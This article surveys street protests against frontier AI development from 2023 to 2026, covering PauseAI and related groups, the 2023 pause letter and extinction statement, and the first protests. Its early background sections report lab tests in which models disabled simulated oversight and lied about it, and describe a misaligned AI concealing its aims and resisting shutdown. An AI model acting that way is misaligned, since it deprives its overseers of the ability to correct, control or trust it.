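# Street Protests Against Frontier AI Development, 2023 to 2026

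## What the protesters oppose and where the protests came from

Since May 2023, activists in Europe, North America and elsewhere have held street protests against the development of more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They want the companies that build the most capable systems to stop, or at least pause until someone can show that the next systems will be safe. The first groups were small, but by 2026 larger coalitions were marching in London and San Francisco. Protesters usually gather outside company offices or near the intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Many of them fear that AI could cause human extinction, while some of the later groups object mainly to harm that AI already does.

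### Frontier AI and the fear of extinction

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time and, by extension, the work of building more capable ones. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit, similarly defines it as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, and adds the robots and agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that developers build on top of such models. What counts as frontier AI therefore changes as models improve, which is awkward for a protest movement because anyone who demands a halt has to say at what point development should stop.

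A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers have the network predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm corrects the weights after each mistake. They then fine-tune the model on smaller, carefully chosen data so that it behaves as they and their users want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, estimates that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford. Those that do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called AI labs. Because there are so few of them, protesters have only a handful of company offices to choose from.

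The fear of extinction starts from how AI models are built. Developers do not write a model's goals into it line by line. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and the resulting goals may conflict with what the developers intended, which researchers call misalignment. Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance. But many researchers and companies, as the UK government noted, explicitly aim to build AI whose general capabilities exceed those of people, and some hope to reach superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A misaligned system of that kind might conceal what it was doing and resist shutdown, since a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. If it succeeded, people would have lost control of a system more capable than themselves, and their survival would depend on its goals.

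According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Laboratory tests provide some evidence on the first two. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged such capabilities too weak for a real loss of control. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that August, cited some early signs suggesting that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were already "an imminent concern". It also described assessing this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

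Some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think that it will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yann LeCun, when he was Meta's AI chief, compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The protesters' case could hold even if LeCun is right about the odds, because it requires only that the risk be too high for a few companies to take on behalf of everyone else.

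### The letter and the statement

Alan Turing and other founders of computing had raised versions of this worry decades earlier, mostly to other specialists. It became a public concern in the spring of 2023. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, the model behind a new version of its chatbot ChatGPT (Guzman 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI conceded that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

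Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose vocabulary the movement adopted. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

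The open letter asked for less than many people thought. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. It proposed to judge whether a system was "more powerful" by the amount of computation used to train it. It also believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Three years later, marchers in San Francisco put a version of this idea to the labs.

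Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, also signed, and the institute had consulted both while drafting the letter. The letter had leaked onto social media before its release, and people maliciously added others' names until the institute improved its checks. The count eventually reached 31,810.

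Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and others thought it was sensationalist and distracted from problems that AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms. The institute replied that it took those harms seriously too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction for many years, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt, because solving misalignment might take decades.

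When the six months ran out, no lab had paused. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recorded hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, but no change of course by the companies. One signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". After a year, the institute's director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up". The letter seems to have helped bring the subject to governments' attention, but it failed completely to secure a pause, and it had no means of applying pressure beyond its signatures.

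A second public statement followed that spring, on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask anyone to stop anything. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not sign. According to the preamble to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the text was kept short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might make that easier.

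The statement's brevity presumably also made it easier for the head of a lab to sign, since signing it committed nobody to a pause or to any particular law. It still helped protesters, who could now stand outside a lab's office and quote the person who ran it. Barten and Meindertsma opened an essay arguing for a pause by citing the statement and the politicians who had since echoed it.

### PauseAI and the groups that followed

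Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Hinton's public warnings made his worry more urgent. *SAFETY FIRST*, a magazine profile published when he was 31, quotes him as saying, "I cry every other day." He put his job on hold, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and founded PauseAI in May 2023. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that month, a week before the extinction statement appeared.

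PauseAI's name echoes the open letter, but its demand is larger. The letter's pause was to last at least six months, while PauseAI's has no end date. Most of these protesters use "pause" to mean a halt to training more powerful general AI systems until their developers can show them to be safe. In duration, at least, PauseAI's position is closer to Yudkowsky's than to the institute's.

PauseAI (2024) set out the details in a written proposal. It calls on individual countries to act at once, above all the United States, where virtually all the leading companies are based. But the group argues that no country or company will give up its advantage for long while rivals carry on, so it wants a treaty signed by all members of the United Nations. An agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size (the proposal's example is one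 billion parameters) and the release of models to users. The proposal would also ban training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. The ban would cover a model if it had more than a trillion parameters, took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or was expected by its developers to outperform GPT-4.

Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips, visiting data centres and monitoring energy use, among other methods. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. If nobody solved misalignment, the pause would be permanent. PauseAI believes that even a solution would not be enough, because a superintelligence is too powerful for any single company or country to control.

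Every leading lab passed the GPT-4 threshold long ago, so applying it in late 2026 would halt all training at the frontier and a good deal behind it. Later versions of the demand refer more loosely to "the most powerful general AI systems". That wording will not go out of date, but it does not specify where to stop.

PauseAI takes its technical demand into the street because it believes politicians need public support to act on it. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They argue that policy experts can persuade a politician like her in private, but only organised voters make it safe for her to act. PauseAI therefore uses protests to show how many people care and how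 seriously. It has operated on less than $600,000 over three years, with activity in more than 15 countries. Da Rui and Fournes also describe the pause as a tool they would exchange for a better one.

Other groups have organised around different demands or methods:

- PauseAI US, under Holly Elmore, shares PauseAI's name and aim but is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach.
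- Stop AI, which activists formed in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, seeks a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at almost any task) and favours civil disobedience on the model of Extinction Rebellion, as UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reported.
- Stop the AI Race, which Michaël Trazzi leads, organised the 2026 San Francisco marches for a conditional pause, meaning a lab's public promise to stop developing frontier models if the other major labs verifiably do the same.
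- Pull the Plug, a British group that dates from late 2025, opposes present harms of AI and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop it.

### Neighbouring protests and the counting of crowds

A demonstration belongs to this movement if its main target is the development of more powerful AI. Many other protests involve AI but have different targets. People who oppose a data centre in their town typically object to its demands on power, water or land, and many would accept it elsewhere. Striking actors and artists want control over their work and likenesses, which studios can grant without any AI lab slowing down. Campaigners against autonomous weapons want limits on a military use of AI, and a separate diplomatic effort is under way to secure them. The Future of Life Institute reported that ministers and UN officials called in September 2026 for treaty negotiations to begin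 that November.

All three causes later supplied allies that the early protesters needed. *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI protesters could learn from the campaigns against genetically modified crops, found that small AI protests had already drawn outsized media coverage but that the movement lacked political allies. But PauseAI's leaders are wary of general anti-AI sentiment, which da Rui and Fournes fear could pull the movement away from its focus on catastrophic risk. The leaders also refuse to work with anyone they expect to foster violence.

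The size of a protest can signal how many people care about its cause, so it matters whether a crowd figure is peak or total attendance. Peak attendance is the largest number of people present at one moment. Total attendance counts everyone who took part at any time during the event, so it can never be lower than the peak. If 200 people stand outside an office in the morning and a different 200 replace them after lunch, the peak is 200 and the total is 400.

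Peak and whole-day attendance figures can differ widely, as they did for a joint event by PauseAI and Pull the Plug in London in February 2026. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* gave an estimate of 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly. Da Rui and Fournes, writing for PauseAI, used 300. These figures could both be accurate because they measure different things. But comparing the peak figure for one march with the whole-day figure for an identical march a few months later would wrongly suggest that attendance had grown by two-thirds.

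Attendance figures also depend on who does the counting. Organisers have a reason to round up, but they are best placed to know who came and went over a long day. A reporter has less of a stake, but may stay for half an hour and estimate by eye. Sign-ups are weaker evidence than either. PauseAI (2023) asked people to register for its Brussels protest on Discord, a chat platform, but some people who register don't attend, and others attend without registering. When only the total is known, the peak can't be calculated from London's ratio of three to five, because the ratio depends on how long an event lasts and how many people leave early.

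## The first protests, May to August 2023

The first wave of protests ran from 19 May to 11 August 2023. PauseAI later listed eleven of them and marked one as not officially its own. It seems that nobody published headcounts for most of them. The few available counts range from two to about six people, so the difference between peak and total attendance hardly matters at this stage.

| Date | Place | Occasion | Reported turnout |
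|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and 22 May | Google DeepMind, London | Effective altruism conference that weekend | 2 |
| 20 May | OpenAI, San Francisco | None stated | No figure |
| 23 May | Microsoft, Brussels | Microsoft event on AI | 5 |
| 24 May | University College London | Talk by Sam Altman | About 6 |
| 3 June | UN headquarters, New York | None stated | No figure |
| 8 June | Parliament Square, London | Britain's announcement of an AI summit | No figure |
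| 16 June | Convention centre, Melbourne | Talk by Sam Altman | "Several" |
| 29 June | Office for AI, London | New government taskforce on AI | No figure |
| 13 July | Foreign Office, London | Coming UN Security Council session on AI | No figure |
| 18 July | Foreign Office, London | The session itself | No figure |
| 11 August | The Hague | None stated | No figure |

### Doubts about protesting at all

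Until 2023, people who worried about AI mostly advised labs and governments. UnHerd reported that they were cautious about campaigning because they wanted to be taken seriously. *Why aren't we protesting AI acceleration in the street?* asked why anyone who really expected AI to wipe out humanity, especially anyone living in San Francisco, was not outside the labs' offices. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, many of whom care about AI risk, and it argued that protest would make experts more credible by showing how worried they were.

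*Alistair's Shortform* asked much the same question on the same forum. It was almost certainly written by Alistair Stewart, a master's student at University College London (UCL) who organised the first London protest. His list of possible tactics ranged from pickets to occupying offices and sabotaging computing infrastructure. He took from Martin Luther King Jr. the theory that activists create tension that forces people to confront an issue they have been ignoring, and that politicians then consider policies they would earlier have dismissed. He thought a halt to AI development might be easier to win than a halt to new fossil fuel licences, since there were fewer companies to stop and arguably less to lose by stopping them.

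Another forum user objected that this could be a case of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic people effectively decide for everyone because any small group can act alone. If ninety-five of a hundred people considering a blockade of OpenAI's office decided that it would do more harm than good, the other five could still go ahead. The objector worried that a blockade could turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work, fill the news with stories about killer robots and make research on alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) "look crazy". They argued that anyone planning a blockade should therefore consult more widely first.

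Stewart asked whether the same was true of protests against oil companies. The objector thought the cases differed. Experts broadly agree that more carbon dioxide is bad, but they do not agree that AI will cause extinction. The first AI protests might set the tone for later ones, whereas there had already been so many climate protests that one more was unlikely to. A badly designed climate policy usually still cuts some emissions, but a badly designed AI policy might achieve nothing.

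Stewart replied that the case for a moratorium did not depend on the risk of extinction, since AI could cause other catastrophes. He also cited a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 32.5%. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who choose to work on a risk are likely to rate it highly. He responded better to the concern about clumsy policy, which he saw as a reason to want competent policy rather than none.

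Stewart's first protest was a very polite picket, so the worry about setting the tone applied to it far less than it would have to a blockade. The worry was still reasonable, since a movement's first protests shape how people see it.

Sceptics also doubted that a handful of people could achieve much without a mass movement. Supporters answered that mass movements start with a handful of people. Some do, but most small groups presumably stay small. PauseAI UK, which grew out of the London protests, still described a very large social movement as its "fundamental bet" in 2026. Nearly two years after the first protest, the group's largest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

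### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

For its London protest, PauseAI (2023) planned two sessions outside Google DeepMind's office in King's Cross, one at lunchtime on Friday 19 May and the other on the evening of Monday 22 May, totalling five hours. In between, the protesters would go to Effective Altruism Global, a conference across town, to look for recruits. PauseAI lists this as a four-day protest.

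The demand was a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The protesters were to stay on the public pavement, break no laws and have respectful conversations with DeepMind's staff. Costumes were welcome. Stewart did not print placards in bulk, partly because he had run out of time and partly because he did not yet know which messages worked. He planned to hand out copies of the Future of Life Institute's open letter instead.

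PauseAI hoped for up to 30 people. "There were just the two of us," Joseph Miller, by then the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The other protester was Stewart. They put up a table and a PauseAI banner and gave out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Valentine Jones in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. Neither article mentions a response from Google DeepMind.

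Stewart wanted to draw public attention and build momentum for a movement, and in particular to set a precedent for a regular protest, perhaps a weekly one. These aims did not need a crowd, although two people with brownies could not put much pressure on one of the world's richest companies. Weekly protests at DeepMind do not seem to have followed, since PauseAI listed no other protest there that summer, but London became the place where the group demonstrated most often.

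PauseAI called a three-day picket outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, starting at 1 p.m. on Saturday 20 May. According to PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), the group chose OpenAI because GPT-4 had put the company in the lead and because its decision to open its models to plugins, which connect them to other software, had sped up AI development. The organisers added that they had "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's staff and thought the company was perfectly placed to support a pause. They also wanted an international summit on AI safety. Two of the three planned days fell on a weekend, when fewer employees were presumably at the office. PauseAI later listed only the first day, so the picket may have ended early.

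### Five people outside Microsoft in Brussels

On Tuesday 23 May, five PauseAI members stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels to protest against an AI event the company was hosting. Volpicelli (2023) covered the protest for Politico in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*. One of the five, Ruben Dieleman, worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats that could wipe out humanity. Another was a robotics student who would not give his name. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, said most members worked in tech or had a background in AI safety. The group's Discord server had about 140 members at the time.

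Microsoft does not usually appear on lists of leading AI labs, but it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. PauseAI argued that this had locked the company into a race with Google and Anthropic that rewarded all of them for working on capabilities and neglecting safety. As OpenAI's main backer, Microsoft was in a good position to support a pause. Brussels was also a good place to reach politicians. The European Union was negotiating its AI law, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was in the city that week to meet legislators. Altman was also touring Europe.

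One protester carried a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". Another placard read "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all", according to the newsletter of the Campaign for AI Safety, a group that also wanted a moratorium.

PauseAI asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were sufficiently prepared. It wanted both a summit and a treaty because neither companies nor governments would want to pause first. Members of the European Parliament working on the AI law had made a similar request a month earlier, calling for an international conference on AI, as Volpicelli noted.

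Microsoft replied in a statement that it was optimistic about AI and that everyone who builds or uses it has an obligation to do so responsibly. The statement, as Volpicelli quoted it, did not address a pause. Meindertsma had also arranged to meet a European Commission official that day, but the meeting was postponed.

Meindertsma said he had wanted to bring worried people together and get them to act, for instance by contacting their politicians. The protest went rather well by that standard and as publicity. Politico and Euronews both covered it, and by the end of June Meaker (2023) had profiled Meindertsma for Wired in *Meet the AI protest group campaigning against human extinction*. An essay by five unknown people would probably have attracted less attention. It helped that the protesters were early, since reporters had few other AI protests to write about.

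### Altman at University College London

The next day Altman spoke at UCL, during a world tour on which he met presidents, prime ministers and students. The queue for the 985-seat auditorium stretched most of the way down a city block, past half a dozen young men with signs, according to Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*. One protester accused Altman through a megaphone of having a Messiah complex. The group handed out a leaflet titled "OpenAI: stop trying to build AGI" and sometimes stopped chanting to talk to curious people.

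Stewart, who had also helped organise this protest, told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI, although the two shared many goals. PauseAI agrees that the event was not officially its own, but the Campaign for AI Safety credited it to PauseAI in its June newsletter. The confusion is understandable, since Stewart had been running PauseAI's picket at DeepMind that same week and was the contact for a later PauseAI protest. The two groups seem to have involved largely the same people.

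Stewart wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment. He planned to make the public aware of the danger so that people would press politicians to regulate AI. He listed job losses, bias, misinformation and polarisation as existing threats from AI, and extinction as a further danger that was not very far off. Protesters later split into separate groups over which of these dangers to emphasise.

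He also cited a survey in which 48% of AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or other grave threats from advanced AI. PauseAI had used what looks like the same result in its Brussels press release, but wrote that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "the end of humanity", leaving out the "other grave threats". The group then asked whether readers would board an aeroplane if half its engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing.

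Another protester, an Oxford student named Gideon Futerman, told The Verge (*Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*) that Altman might be "selling a grift", in which case he was hyping systems that already did known harm, and somebody should probably stop them anyway. If Altman really was building general intelligence, Futerman said, the dangers were far bigger. The first half of this argument needs more support than Futerman gave it, because plenty of products do some harm without anyone wanting to ban them.

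Inside, Altman told a friendly audience that the world should treat systems capable of becoming superintelligent at least as seriously as nuclear material. He also called alignment "a technically solvable problem". Afterwards he came out and talked to the protesters for a minute or so about OpenAI's approach of developing capabilities and safeguards together. Stewart told The Verge that he "left that conversation slightly more worried than I was before".

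Altman chatted with the protesters for a minute and did not become hostile. That is weak evidence of how a lab would react to protests, but there is little other evidence from that spring. Six days later, the extinction statement was published with his signature. There is no reason to think the protesters influenced this, but the statement weakened the worry that talking about extinction outside a lab would make the subject look crazy.

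### Which protest came first

PauseAI and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) both call the Brussels protest PauseAI's "first public action". The organisers of the San Francisco protest had advertised it as "the first protest in history to address AI safety". Miller identifies the DeepMind protest as the first.

The first protest was most likely at Google DeepMind on Friday 19 May, the day before the OpenAI picket in San Francisco. PauseAI's published plan, its list and Miller's memory all support this. But on Wednesday 24 May Kahn wrote that the picketing of DeepMind had begun "earlier this week", which fits the Monday session better. If nobody turned up on the Friday, San Francisco was first, though Kahn could easily have been vague about a detail at the end of an article on something else. Brussels can't have been first, because Volpicelli's report on it mentioned that PauseAI had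 already organised similar protests at DeepMind and OpenAI.

PauseAI may date its beginning to the Brussels protest because it was the one the press covered, and probably the first that Meindertsma organised himself. The claim to be first "in history" depends on what counts as AI safety, since the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had held street protests against autonomous weapons before any of these.

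### From company offices to governments

After UCL, the protesters turned mainly to governments. PauseAI announced a candlelit vigil outside the United Nations in New York at sunset on Saturday 3 June. Its press release was much the same as the one for Brussels and repeated the request for a summit. PauseAI's own list is the only source indicating that the vigil and the protests on 8 and 29 June took place.

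On 7 June the British government announced that it would host the first global AI summit that autumn. A summit was half of what PauseAI had asked for in Brussels fifteen days earlier, but the five-person protest on the Rue Montoyer is very unlikely to have caused the decision. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had been talking to the heads of the labs, and the extinction statement had appeared the week before.

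The summit announcement changed what the protesters needed to ask for. PauseAI (2023) called a protest in Parliament Square for the next afternoon and urged Sunak to put a pause at the top of the summit's agenda. It worried that autumn might be too late, and suggested that Britain and the United States could at least pause until the summit met. OpenAI said that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult".

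Altman's tour reached Melbourne on 16 June. PauseAI scheduled two protest sessions outside his talk at the convention centre, one as the audience arrived and one as it left (PauseAI, 2023). Michael Huang organised the protest and "several activists" took part, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (Samoylov, 2023). The protesters addressed their press release to the Australian government, which they wanted to lead on a pause.

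In London, Sunak had introduced a taskforce on AI safety with an initial £100 million and put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge. In April, Hogarth had published an article titled "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI". But Sunak wrote on Twitter that the taskforce should also "dramatically speed up UK AI capability". PauseAI (2023) pointed to this contradiction and called a protest outside the government's Office for AI on 29 June. It wanted Britain to pause alone as an example to others, though in Brussels it had argued that countries have good reasons not to go first. These positions are compatible, but PauseAI did not explain why Britain would accept the disadvantage of pausing first.

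In July PauseAI went back to asking for a global measure. It gathered outside the Foreign Office on 13 July to ask the UN Security Council for a pause on the largest training runs (PauseAI, 2023). Britain held the Council's presidency that month and had arranged its first session on AI for 18 July, with the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, in the chair. PauseAI reasoned that the Council was one of very few bodies that could produce a treaty. That was optimistic, because any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could have vetoed a binding measure.

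Protesters returned to the same spot on 18 July while the Council was meeting, as PauseAI (2023) announced that day. PauseAI's website lists a companion protest at the UN in New York as cancelled. The Council discussed risks such as autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear weapons. The Campaign for AI Safety called the session "a great start" but still wanted a moratorium.

The last protest of the summer was in the Netherlands, where PauseAI had begun. The organisers announced it for 12 July but held it on 11 August, at Wijnhaven in The Hague. According to the Campaign for AI Safety, they gave speeches, handed out flyers, talked to residents and called on the Dutch government to prioritise reducing the risks of AI. By then PauseAI was preparing to protest in several countries before the British summit.

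## Meta, the first international protest day and Bletchley Park, autumn 2023

On Friday 29 September 2023, while PauseAI prepared for the summit, 25 people gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop publishing the weights of its AI models. Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist and had worked at a think tank, organised the protest. She had heard about AI risk through effective altruism for ten years but began working on it only that April, after the open letter.

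Elmore explained her reasons in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview on the podcast The Inside View. She said that people in AI safety had long assumed the public would not understand the problem, but new polls showed strong support for regulation. She thought protests were the obvious next step, found that others were less keen, and organised one herself. The headcount also comes from Elmore; her interviewer, Michaël Trazzi, who later led Stop the AI Race, suggested ten but admitted that he hadn't counted. PauseAI marks the protest as not officially its own, although Elmore soon began setting up PauseAI US.

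### Why Meta could not take its models back

Anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run the model without its developer's help, and anyone with some expertise can modify it. OpenAI and Google kept their weights private and offered access to their models through an API, which lets a program send requests and receive answers. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models in February 2023, and within weeks somebody leaked the weights online. Meta then released the next generation, Llama 2, to the public, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*.

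The protesters called such releases irreversible because a developer cannot recall them. If a company discovers that criminals are misusing a model behind an API, it can block them, retrain the model or switch it off. Once the weights are public, people keep copies that the company cannot find or delete. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests offers limited protection, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune it again. Elmore (2023) wrote in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, "Meta's models are not safe if anyone can remove the safety measures." According to the press notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), she chose Meta because it planned to keep publishing weights, unlike the other top labs.

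Defenders of open release say it builds trust because outsiders can inspect the model. DailyAI noted that they also argue it gives more people access to the technology. Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, later called it "ridiculous" to imagine a world with "an API for intelligence" (Hays, 2024).

Both sides could be right about the facts, since outsiders can study an open model more closely and its developer can't withdraw it once it's released. They disagree mainly about whether a powerful model is more dangerous when anyone can modify it or when a few companies control it, and the answer depends on what the model can do.

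In September 2023 this was the weakest part of the protesters' case. One commenter on Elmore's announcement expected the existing Llama models to do considerably more good than harm, and warned that calling them "unsafe" would make people less likely to believe later warnings about far more capable systems. Elmore replied that they were already unsafe for some uses and that future releases would be worse. Another commenter, who planned to attend despite being vaguely against stopping AI development, thought Llama was not yet dangerous but that continued releases would eventually help terrorists. This commenter argued that a single biological attack would probably outweigh all the benefits. Someone else doubted that a model without training data from real laboratories would help a bioterrorist more than Google does.

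Elmore had also accused Meta of exploiting the good name of open-source software, since the Open Source Initiative said Llama had never qualified as open source. Commenters saw that this contradicted her main demand, because the protesters would have been worse off if Meta had responded by making its models fully open source. She dropped the point and wrote, "I am learning!"

In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, published by jacobjacob, Elmore told Miles, a YouTuber who makes videos about AI safety, that even the simplified message was harder to convey than she had expected. Miles had attended the protest with a sign that read "Careful Now", partly because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign.

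The protest started at 4 p.m. so the protesters could talk to employees on their way home. Elmore had said beforehand that a dozen people or fewer would be a success if they learned something and got media attention. Two dozen came, and she got almost more press interest than she could handle. She suspected this was partly because many journalists already wanted to say things about Meta.

Meta kept releasing open models after the protest. In August 2026 it launched another family of them and promised to publish the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's.

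### Seven cities on 21 October

On Saturday 21 October, eleven days before the summit, PauseAI held the first international protest day, a date on which groups in several countries demonstrate with shared demands. PauseAI (2023) announced protests in San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen.

The plan had kept changing. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) had earlier advertised protests in Jerusalem, Brussels, Italy and Germany, and PauseAI's press release announced protests in eight countries, including Israel and Germany. Protests probably took place in seven cities in six countries. That figure comes from *TOMORROW* (2023), an announcement on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI alignment. Elmore also remembered seven protests.

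San Francisco is the only city for which a participant's account and a headcount are available. Protesters in orange shirts met in a park for two hours. The participant put the turnout at 30 to 40, and guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past and that perhaps a quarter of the groups on foot took a flyer. About 80% of the protesters were people the participant already knew from the Bay Area's AI alignment, effective altruism and rationalist circles. The participant concluded that the campaign had not yet sparked "some kind of independent protest movement".

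There is little evidence of the protests in the other cities. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) later celebrated protests "around the world" in a newsletter but didn't name any cities. Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, reported that the London protest was planned for 2 p.m. in Parliament Square Gardens, but the article appeared the day before the protest. Most of the seven protests probably went ahead, though some may have been tiny.

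PauseAI had predicted that the international protest day would be the largest protest yet for an AI moratorium, "by a wide margin". It very likely was the largest, since San Francisco alone drew more people than the Meta protest and at least five times as many as any summer protest with a known headcount. The margin is unknown because nobody seems to have published a total. Multiplying San Francisco's figure by seven would probably far overstate the total, because few other cities have so many people who already worry about AI.

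The protests had little central organisation. PauseAI's page provided a common text and press release, and most cities had their own sign-up form or Facebook event. Anyone whose country was not listed could propose a protest on Discord. A separate group, Align the World, organised the Ottawa protest.

Elmore said that each of her two San Francisco protests cost around $2,000, not counting her own salary. The participant who had estimated the turnout objected that many protesters' time was worth at least $100 an hour, which would bring the real cost to more than $10,000. Others doubted that people would have spent their Saturday earning money, and one said they would have paid to be there.

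In the common text, PauseAI asked policymakers to forbid companies from building a superintelligence, through regulations and hardware restrictions that would apply before training began. As at Meta, the reason for acting so early was that it is hard to stop a capability from spreading once it exists. PauseAI also asked companies to support a pause in principle, and summit delegates to put safety before economic growth. The request to companies resembles the conditional pause that marchers demanded in 2026, but PauseAI asked for a statement of support, not a commitment to stop. In London, Alistair Stewart again raised dangers besides extinction and, talking to Foot, added state surveillance to the list he had given in May.

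Some of the organisers had doubts about their own demand. Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma (2023), in *The International PauseAI Protest*, advertised the day with a long list of open questions. The only one they answered confidently was whether the current level of risk was acceptable, and they said it was not. They worried that if chips kept improving during a pause, AI could advance dangerously fast once the pause ended, a problem called "hardware overhang". They also asked whether open models would make a pause impossible to enforce and whether protests would turn AI safety into a partisan issue.

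One co-organiser of the protest day told Elmore that he was surer about advocating a pause than about the pause itself. Even if a pause were a mistake, demanding one might force companies to try harder on safety. Miles felt it was almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore answered that people who see a "Pause AI" sign take away a more general message, that AI is dangerous and that there is an alternative to building it. Passers-by may read the sign that way, but a legislator who agreed with it would still have to decide what to pause and for how long.

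A LessWrong commenter objected to protests altogether, calling them a "symmetric weapon", presumably because they work as well for a bad cause as for a good one. The commenter also feared that a movement would struggle to reverse its position in public if, say, speeding up AI turned out to be safer. The organisers' published doubts suggest that they could change their minds, but people who had joined because of a two-word slogan might not follow them.

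### Outside the fence at Bletchley Park

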